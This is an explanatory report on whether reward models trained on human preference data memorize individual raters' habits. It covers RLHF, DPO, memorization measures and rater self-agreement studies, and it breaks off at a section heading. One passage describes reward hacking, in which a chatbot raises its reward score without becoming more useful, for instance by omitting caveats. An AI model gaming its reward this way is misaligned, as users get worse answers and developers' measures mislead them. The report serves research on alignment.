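# Do models memorize individual raters' quirks from human preference data?

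## How raters' choices train a model, and what memorizing a rater would mean

Human preference data are records of the choices people make between answers from language models. A language model at first only continues text in the style of its training material. Developers use preference data to turn it into a chatbot that follows instructions and gives answers people like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is appealing partly because most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

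Raters, many of them contractors, compare the answers. They disagree with one another, and with their own earlier choices when they compare the same answers again. Training on their choices may therefore teach a model more than the views they share. The model might also learn individual raters' consistent preferences, such as a dislike of long answers, or memorize labels that a tired rater entered by mistake. Experiments can test whether this happens, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing how a rater's choice changes a model during training and what "memorizing a rater" would mean.

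### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and judged the answers. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was. The model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one preference pair, and a training set contains many thousands of these pairs.

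Raters often rank several answers at once, which yields more pairs for the same reading time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Each ranking therefore contained between six and 36 pairs.

The pairs then train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it sets the probability that a rater prefers $A$ at

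$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gap between the two scores is therefore the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of $A$'s chance to $B$'s. $A$ has a 50% chance of being chosen when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

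Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimizes the average over all $n$ pairs of the negative log-probability of the choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose the current gap is 1 in favor of $A$. The pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the rater chose $A$ and 1.31 if the rater chose $B$. The pull on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater did not choose, which is 0.27 if the rater chose $A$ and 0.73 if the rater chose $B$, so the surprising label pulls nearly three times as hard as the expected one. If a hundred raters label the same pair and 73 of them choose $A$, these pulls cancel at a gap of about 1, where the model gives $A$ a probability of 73%.

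When a pair has only one label, no opposing label can offset it, so the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the two scores grows. This happens whether the label reflects a common view or one rater's mood that day. The gap stays limited because the same parameters must also score all the other pairs, and because developers stop training after about one pass through the data. Single labels are the usual case. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, to save money, they had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor.

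### From a score to a chatbot

InstructGPT's training had three steps. Contractors first wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The reward model came next. In the last step, the chatbot wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusted the chatbot in small steps so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Writing $\pi$ for the chatbot, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the version from which this step starts, the goal is

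$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the chatbot for drifting from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is trustworthy only on answers that resemble the ones raters saw. Without it, the chatbot can drift toward odd answers that score well for bad reasons. The 31,000 prompts used in this last step carried no human labels, so the raters influence it only through the effect of their earlier choices on the reward model's scores.

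Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalized goal above, whose best solution has a known form: the ideal chatbot gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can turn that equation round and solve it for the reward:

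$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out. Call the remaining term $s(y)$: it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability at the start. The loss on one pair then contains nothing but the chatbot's own probabilities, present and past:

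$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the chatbot currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The chatbot itself acts as the reward model, and an answer's reward is the change in its log-probability since training began. The questions about memorization in reward models therefore apply to DPO as well, though in DPO the labels train the chatbot directly.

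Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classes DPO and its descendants as direct alignment algorithms, within a wider family of preference fine-tuning methods. In a May 2025 post on sycophancy in ChatGPT, OpenAI described imitation training followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources, so raters' choices need not be the only influence on a current chatbot.

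### Four parts of one label

One answer in the presidential pair is wrong, so the pair can't show why raters differ. In a modified pair, both answers name Ramaphosa, but answer A also advises checking a recent source, while answer B gives only the name. Reasonable people can disagree about which is better, and four things affect the label a rater gives.

The *real quality difference* is how strongly the chatbot's future users would, on average, favor A. *Pool bias* is a preference that most of the hired raters share but those users do not. For example, paid raters might reward anything that looks thorough. A *rater quirk* is a way in which one rater consistently differs from the pool's average across prompts, such as finding caveats irritating wherever they appear. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one rater's judgments of the same pair at different times, caused by fatigue, haste or mood.

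In log-odds, quality, pool bias and quirk simply add. With figures invented for the purpose:

| Part added | Size | Running total for A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality difference | +0.8 | +0.8 | 69% |
| Pool bias | +0.2 | +1.0 | 73% |
| This rater's quirk | −1.4 | −0.4 | 40% |

An average rater, whose quirk is zero, chooses A 73% of the time, and the rater who dislikes caveats chooses it 40% of the time. Occasion noise has no row in the table because it has no fixed size or direction, but it is why the table ends in percentages rather than definite choices. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) formalize this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each rater has a fixed utility for each answer, and a random disturbance drawn from a Gumbel distribution is added to each utility at the moment of choosing. The difference between two disturbances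 follows a logistic distribution, so the rater's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with that rater's own utilities in place of the common score.

A pooled figure of 73% could mean that every rater wavers and would pick A on roughly three readings out of four, or that 73% of the raters always pick A and the others never do. A dataset with one label per pair looks the same in both cases. There is something about individual raters to memorize only in the second case, where all the variation comes from who the rater is.

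Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats a numerical rating as the score the rater would settle on given unlimited care, plus that rater's own noise. The variance of the labels on an item is then the sum of the variance between raters and the variance within them, and these cannot be separated if each rater labels each item only once. Lail does not need to separate them, because collecting more labels shrinks neither. A study of quirks does, and it can either ask the same rater about the same pair again or use an identifier to follow one rater across many prompts. A rater who rejects the caveated answer in ninety pairs out of a hundred is showing more than tiredness.

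Similar terms appear in *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarizes for cancer doctors. The book separates bias, an error that judges share, from level noise (one judge is steadily harsher than another) and pattern noise (judges respond differently to particular cases), which includes occasion noise (the same judge varies from one time to another). Pairwise choices remove level noise, since a rater who marks every answer two points lower still picks the same winner. The quirks that remain in preference pairs are therefore the stable part of pattern noise.

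A quirk also differs from carelessness, so filtering out "unreliable" raters is a separate task from allowing for raters with other tastes. Liu and colleagues review models that give every rater a multiplier on the score gap, high for consistent raters and low for erratic ones. A multiplier of 0.3 on the average rater's gap of +1.0 lowers the chance of choosing A to 57%, and a multiplier of zero lowers it to 50%. As long as the multiplier is not negative, carelessness can't make a rater favor B, but the quirk in the table does.

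The reward model learns only the sum of quality and pool bias. More labels from the same pool will make the +1.0 estimate more precise, but they can't show that 0.2 of it comes from the pool's bias. Separating the two requires judgments from the chatbot's intended users.

### Three things that "memorizing a rater" can mean

Suppose the rater who dislikes caveats labeled this pair and chose B, and the finished reward model scores B above A. This doesn't show that the model has memorized the rater, because at least three quite different mechanisms could have produced the same result.

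**Pair memorization.** The model may predict this label better just because this pair was in its training data and it linked these two texts to that label. This doesn't imply any change in its predictions for other prompts. The model can memorize the pair equally well whether the label reflects the rater's quirk or a misclick.

The test is a comparison between models that did and did not train on the pair. Vitaly Feldman proposed the underlying measure in 2020 for classifiers, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) carried it over to language models. If $M$ is a model's performance on an example $z$, then

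$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid z \text{ in the training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid z \text{ not in the training data}\big],$$

where the averages run over many models, each of which trained on a different random subset of the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, adapt it to preference pairs by taking $M$ to be the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. If models that saw the pair put 90% on B and models that did not put 30% on it, counterfactual memorization is 0.6. If both groups put 90% on B, it is zero, and the model had no need of the label. The difference hides the level, as Verhoeven and colleagues note, because two high figures and two low ones give the same result, so they also report both terms separately.

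In **rater recognition**, the model infers from its input who probably labeled the pair and adjusts its prediction to that person, on new prompts as well as old ones. Standard training doesn't identify the rater, since, as *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) notes, the usual loss drops the index that marks the rater. But the input may still contain clues. In PRISM, the raters wrote their own prompts, so a person's spelling, favorite subjects or way of asking could identify them.

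A reward model gives identical text identical scores, so without a clue to the rater's identity it cannot predict 40% for one rater and 73% for the rest. Researchers can therefore test for recognition by holding a set of new prompts and answers fixed and changing only the clue. If the gap between the answers' scores moves from +1.0 to about −0.4 when the signature of the rater who hates caveats is added, and moves back when it is removed, the model has recognized the rater and applied that rater's habit to new examples.

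**A shift in everyone's scores.** The quirk may also leak into the common score, so that caveats lose value on all prompts, whoever is asking. No recognition is involved, and perhaps no single pair is memorized either. How much this matters depends on the rater's share of the relevant labels. If the caveat-hater supplied one label in fifty on pairs of this kind, and average raters the others, the best-fitting gap would slip from 1.0 to 0.97. At one label in five it would fall to 0.69. (In this example the shift happens to bring the score closer to the +0.8 that users would give, so a quirk in the common score is not always a harm. It can offset a bias of the pool.)

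One could detect such a shift by training the reward model twice, once with this rater's labels and once with an equal number of other raters' labels in their place, and comparing the scores on new prompts that contain no trace of the rater. Without the replacement labels, a change in scores might only reflect the smaller dataset.

The mechanisms can occur together, so the choice of what to hold out matters. An experiment can measure the model's performance on one of a rater's pairs after training on all of the rater's pairs, after training on all but that one, and after training on none of them. The drop from the first condition to the second is pair memorization. The drop from the second to the third comes from what the model learned from the rater's other labels, either through recognition or through a shift in the common score, and the swap of clues can then distinguish those two. An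 experiment that always removes a rater's pairs together measures only the sum of the two drops. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by user in this way because a rater's habits would otherwise leak from the training pairs into the held-out ones. Their measure is therefore somewhat broader than the word "pair" suggests.

High accuracy on the training data does not establish recognition or a shift. A model that had stored each label as an isolated fact would score perfectly on those pairs, but the rater would have no effect on how it handled new prompts. A model that had learned only what the raters have in common would also score well if most of the pairs were easy, so accuracy alone does not prove pair memorization either. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the condition that an example counts as memorized only if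 training with it rather than without it makes a large difference.

### Why the answer matters

Whether a model memorizes raters' quirks affects whose preferences a chatbot serves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged aligning InstructGPT to a specific group of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that pooling the choices of such a group does not produce a neutral human preference. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) hold the organization that builds the application responsible for answering whose preferences count, and with what weight. If quirks pass into the shared score, the answer depends partly on who happened to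 label the most pairs.

Whether that is a fault depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. A dislike of caveats is an error in a rater who stands in for the designers. In a representative, it is closer to a vote, which should count, but only once. If raters supply evidence of what a community thinks, the dislike is a valid data point about the community, but a poor guide to it if one person supplies a fifth of the data.

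If the same raters labeled the training and test sets, a reward model can also raise its test accuracy by learning their habits, and that gain won't carry over to other raters. A rater-disjoint split prevents this by keeping each rater's labels in only one set. Raj trained a reward model on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 people and tested it on 5,402 pairs from 278 others. The InstructGPT prompts were split by customer, which keeps each customer's prompts in one set but does not separate the contractors who did the labeling. In PRISM, the person who writes the prompt is also the rater, so one split separates both. Even a rater-disjoint test does not remove pool bias, because new raters from the same pool share it.

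The three mechanisms would also affect later training differently. Reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores well, and Verhoeven and colleagues warn that a reward model that has absorbed accidental features of its dataset invites reward hacking, in which scores rise without the answers becoming more useful. A single memorized pair offers little to exploit, because the chatbot will seldom write that exact answer to that exact prompt. If the reward model recognizes a rater, users who happen to write like that rater would get answers to the rater's taste. A penalty on caveats in the common score applies to every prompt, so the chatbot can raise its score each time by leaving the caveat out.

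## How much raters disagree with each other and with themselves

A model can memorize a rater's quirk only if the rater has one, and a single label can't show that, since the rater might choose differently on another occasion. To find out how much of a choice is stable, one has to compare how often two labels from the same rater match with how often labels from two different raters match on the same preference pair.

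Leave ties aside and let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ chooses answer A. Two independent labels from that rater match with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. Averaging this over all raters and subtracting the match rate for two different raters gives

$$\text{agreement with self} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

where the variance runs across raters. Take the two ways in which a pool can arrive at 73% for A. If every rater wavers equally, the variance is zero and both rates are 61%. If every rater's choice is fixed, two different raters still agree 61% of the time, but each rater's agreement with himself or herself is 100%. So disagreement between raters, however large, can't show that quirks exist. Even the full difference between the two rates is only an upper limit on quirks, because a rater may have a fixed reaction to one particular poem that has no bearing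 on any other prompt.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, is a good source for how often raters agree with each other. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the data to train reward models, reports that there were 227 raters and that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the labels are ties. MultiPref assumes that raters within each group do not vary, and leaves that assumption for others to test.

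*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts who labeled each comparison in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. Two people choosing at random among A, B and tie, in roughly MultiPref's proportions, would disagree about 65% of the time, so the experts agreed more often than chance. The disagreement rate also includes cases where one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie, which can raise it a great deal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two human judges gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases but named opposite winners in only 10%.

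Comparing experts with crowdworkers is also difficult because each pool has only two raters, so there is no majority when they disagree. Jha therefore looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. The result was similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where its authors and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items. Tie-breaking rules would allow all 10,461 comparisons to be used, but the share of opposite winners then ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule.

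The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. Suppose the four raters, two per pool, are interchangeable, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Both pools would then be unanimous on 46% of comparisons, and on 11% of those they would choose opposite answers. Splitting the same four raters at random into two pairs would give the proper baseline, but Jha does not report one.

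### Why a ranking survives when single labels do not

Jha also ranked the six models by the experts' labels and by the crowd's, and the two rankings were identical. A model's rank depends on its win rate, which is an average over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the two pools name opposite winners in 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons. If switching from experts to crowd turns 50 losses into wins and 42 wins into losses, the model's win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. In MultiPref, the actual shifts ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points.

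Whether such shifts reorder a ranking depends on how far apart the models are. Two neighbors in Jha's ranking were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of trading places. When Jha drew new samples of comparisons from the data, at least one model moved in 28% of them. For ten models spread over the same range, Jha puts the chance of a change at 86%, and for twenty it is nearly certain. (This assumes that the shifts are independent and the models evenly spaced, which only six models can hardly test.)

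Reward-model training uses the labels one at a time, so each of the 92 reversed labels pushes the reward gap on its pair in the opposite direction. Where the reversals have no pattern, some of these effects will cancel in the parameters that all pairs share, but a model that memorizes a pair retains that pair's label, reversed or not. Jha only conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between pools.

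Jha did measure the behavior of AI judges, language models that developers use in place of humans to pick the better answer. Developers usually justify using them by reporting how often they agree with people. Jha ran three open-weight models, two from Qwen and one from Google, on a sample of 2,500 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. On the items where a judge kept its choice when the order changed, all three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The gap is small, and it shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when all items are counted. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of items.

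Jha first suggested that the experts' labels were noisier, so any judge would match them less often, but withdrew this explanation because it predicts the largest lean in the steadiest judge, which had the smallest. The judges' own training data may also have come from paid crowdworkers, in which case the pool's bias would have passed into the models, but Jha had no information about the training data to check this.

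### What the disagreements are about

A second way to look for quirks is to read the pairs on which people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five people scored each answer. Even with slight preferences and ties set aside, raters favored different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The paper sorts samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting and unclear prompts came next, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

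Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. If so, models have plenty of quirks to learn, but the evidence is indirect. When one answer has 356 words and the other 53, raters could have disagreed about length, but the word counts don't establish whether the rater who chose the short answer generally prefers short answers, or would choose it again next week. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the raters twice, and they classified pairs of answers rather than tracking one person's choices across many pairs.

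Raters may also disagree because they have little preference between the answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to a majority of the raters. Participants accepted about two thirds of the answers overall, so chance alone would produce a figure close to 79%. Still, the result suggests that forced choices may hide cases where a rater finds both answers acceptable. That rater has to pick one anyway, and there is no reason to expect the same pick next time.

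### The same person on similar items

Evidence on whether people agree with themselves comes mostly from datasets that weren't designed to measure it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people. About 1,400 of them went on to talk with language models, usually in six conversations, with two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise within each person's ratings because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

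In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. To elicit disagreement, they drew 64% of the prompts from the middle of the range between harmless and clearly harmful. The raters' measured traits, such as education, politics and moral values, explained only about 2% of the variance in scores, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Raters' quirks could explain more than that 2%, because a person can have a stable leaning that no questionnaire captures.

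Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched both datasets for people who contradicted themselves. They drew on two ideas from the behavioral sciences. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. A *constructed preference* is a judgment that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question draws attention to, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. In this report's terms, a non-attitude produces occasion noise, and so does a constructed preference unless the same wording always moves the same rater in the same direction.

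Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. But the median rater's rate was 56.4%, which they took to mean that a typical rater gives conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs.

The two figures come from different data. The median apparently comes from a much larger pool in the appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent. (In PluriHarms, both figures come from the same 673 pairs and are close, at 35.7% and 36.7%.) PRISM's larger pool may consist mostly of pairs of answers to the same opening prompt. Four answers to one prompt form six such pairs, so 8,011 conversations would yield at most 48,066, and somewhat fewer once failed answers drop out. If so, most of the "inconsistent"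 pairs are cases where someone liked one model's answer better than another's, which is the judgment the task asked for. This would also explain why the rate stays between 54% and 55% however strictly the researchers match the prompts.

Even the 19.9% overstates how much raters contradict themselves. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those came from the same model. The scores in these 44 real repeats differ by 35 points on average. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the model answers "Hello" with a friendly greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled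 view.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases by whether they could imagine a stable preference about the content. They therefore labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but a careless rater would produce the same conflicting scores. Some of the repeats may not be separate occasions, since PRISM's later turns show two answers from the same model side by side, and short replies can be identical. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, the analysis covers only conflicting scores, so the 44 cases prove that people contradict themselves but don't show how often.

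PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, only seven pairs of similar ones. The researchers expected different scores for four of these pairs because one prompt asks for something worse. Their counts imply that 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings were large differences in the expected direction. The other three pairs, which they judged equivalent in meaning, are a better test of consistency. In these, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, and one person scored two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. But the average score also fell, from 80 for the first version to 65 for the second. Many raters evidently found the first version worse, perhaps because it mentions ignoring alarms, so the differences in this pair partly reflect a shared reaction to wording rather than occasion noise.

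### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured each rater's inconsistency as the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. Raters who carefully separate mild from severe requests within a theme will also have a high ratio, even if they never contradict themselves.

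They then simulated verdicts by drawing five raters at a time and counting a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure for removing inconsistent raters is 18.6%, which matches the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, but the correct figure is 11.3%. Verdicts on borderline prompts change easily in any case, and they did not compare these results with removing half the raters at random.

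A firmer result is that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This looks like a lasting difference in how strict people are. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters to reduce noise would also disproportionately remove lenient ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models, with extra parameters for each rater, could absorb the inconsistency. They agree that such models exist, but argue that a response with no preference behind it should be thrown out, while one that depends on wording calls for a better question, and a single noise parameter can't separate the two cases. They also argue that errors which depend on wording or content may not average out over many labels. Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation, but they reply that inconsistencies persist among people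 who passed attention checks, and vary with content and phrasing. That is evidence against carelessness as the whole explanation, though carelessness can't be ruled out for "Hello". The cause makes little difference for a model that learns from the labels, because a score of 10 is equally useless as evidence about the rater whether it was given out of boredom or for lack of an opinion. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in the data that developers use, or how much it affects finished models.

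### A direct retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) studies whether users like chatbots to draw on remembered facts about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. In a small retest three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better.

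With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people took part. Some of the 24 changes were probably not reversals, because all 75 first choices named a winner and a second verdict of "about the same" seems to count as a change. But people may remember what they chose three days before, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

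A repeat rate of 68% also doesn't mean that 32% of labels are wrong, because either of the two choices can differ from the rater's usual answer. If a rater is equally inconsistent on every pair, a 68% repeat rate means they pick their usual answer 80% of the time. If they are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the figure is 68%. The same reasoning gives the highest accuracy possible for a model that knows the rater perfectly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences with the repeat rate of 73.9%, implying that little is left to learn. The true limit is between 74% and 85%, so the model may have missed some quirks.

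Raters are more consistent with themselves on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. This shows that raters can be consistent when they have something definite to judge, but it is weak evidence about how stable their preferences are, because similarity is arguably a more factual matter than preference.

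If people agree with themselves only a little more than with others, much of the disagreement in preference data is occasion noise, and models have little about any individual rater to memorize. The 68.0% rate of self-agreement can't be compared with a rate of agreement between raters from another study, because the tasks differ. InstructGPT's raters, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, yet on the same pairs people cannot, on average, agree with others more than with themselves. No second person judged the 75 retested pairs, which drew on each participant's own history, so we don't know how often one would have made the same choice. If the rate were 63%, the formula at the start would put the standard deviation of raters' probabilities at about 16 percentage points. At 50%, it would be 30 points, and quirks could be substantial.

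### Why most datasets cannot settle it

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or merge several labels into one. Neither kind can be used to study disagreement between raters. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores but later added the individual ones. The individual scores show how much raters differ on the same answer, but tracing one person's leanings also requires a rater identifier.

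| Data | People per item | Same person judges the same item again | Rater identifiable across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | No | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | No | No |
| PRISM | 1 | Only by accident | Yes |
| PluriHarms | 100 | No, only similar prompts | Yes |
| Retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 1 | Yes, 75 pairs | Yes |

Comparing how often raters disagree with each other and with themselves requires several raters per item and planned repeat ratings by the same rater. None of these datasets has both. Rater identifiers alone still allow a search for quirks, as in the PRISM experiments on what reward models memorize.

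Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking consistency by showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But repeats would not reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "kind", because that rater's answers would be consistent. For developers who wanted one shared standard, this difference is a flaw in the measurement. Because the habit recurs from prompt to prompt, a model could also learn it.

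## What a reward model learns when raters are pooled without names

A rater who shows the same habit across prompts leaves a pattern in the labels, but standard training discards the rater's name. What a reward model learns from the pooled labels then depends on how many labels each rater supplied and on which prompts.

### More labels, more influence

Suppose three raters compare answers that differ only in layout. One always prefers bullet points and supplies 60% of the labels. The other two always prefer prose and supply 20% each. The training loss is lowest when the model gives bullets a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in favor of bullets, even though two of the three raters prefer prose. If each rater had supplied a third of the labels, the probability would have been 0.33 and the gap −0.69, in favor of prose.

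In general, if rater $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the labels and chooses answer A with probability $p_i$, the best-fitting probability is

$$P(A) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i .$$

A reward model trained on pooled ratings learns a "consensus" that is an average over labels, so a contractor who works three times as fast as a colleague has three times the influence.

A developer who has kept rater identifiers can correct the imbalance between raters who supplied many labels and those who supplied few by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its rater supplied. Without identifiers, nobody can detect the imbalance, because 60 labels from one person look the same as one label each from 60 people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training data of reward models because preference data are noisy and come from many sources, but the goal is a model specialized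 for a chosen target, which doesn't necessarily give every rater equal influence.

### When the prompt gives the rater away

Suppose the same three raters supply 1,000 labels, 300 of them on cooking prompts, and the rater who likes bullets labels all the cooking prompts. Every cooking label favors bullets, so the gap on those prompts keeps growing until training stops. Of the other 700 labels, 300 come from this rater and 400 from the two who like prose, so the probability of bullets is 0.43 and the gap is −0.29. The model now favors bullets for recipes and prose for everything else. It will do the same on new prompts, so it has learned one rater's habit even though the labels carry no names.

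The labels would look the same whether one rater or everyone preferred bullets in recipes. We can tell the two cases apart only from other people's judgments of cooking answers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is one example. Others are the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following. In these terms, a cooking prompt partly uncovers the hidden context. If $P(i \mid x)$ is the probability that rater $i$ labeled input $x$, the best prediction for that input is

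$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, p_i(x).$$

When developers assign prompts to raters at random and the text holds no other clue, $P(i \mid x)$ is the same for every input, and all the quirks blend into one average. A quirk is learnable as that rater's own when something in the input predicts the rater. The clue can be weak. If the bullet-lover had labeled 80% of the cooking pairs instead of all of them, the model would still have put bullets at 0.8 there. (Some experiments give the model the rater's identity outright, which makes the clue perfect.)

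### Pooled training as an election

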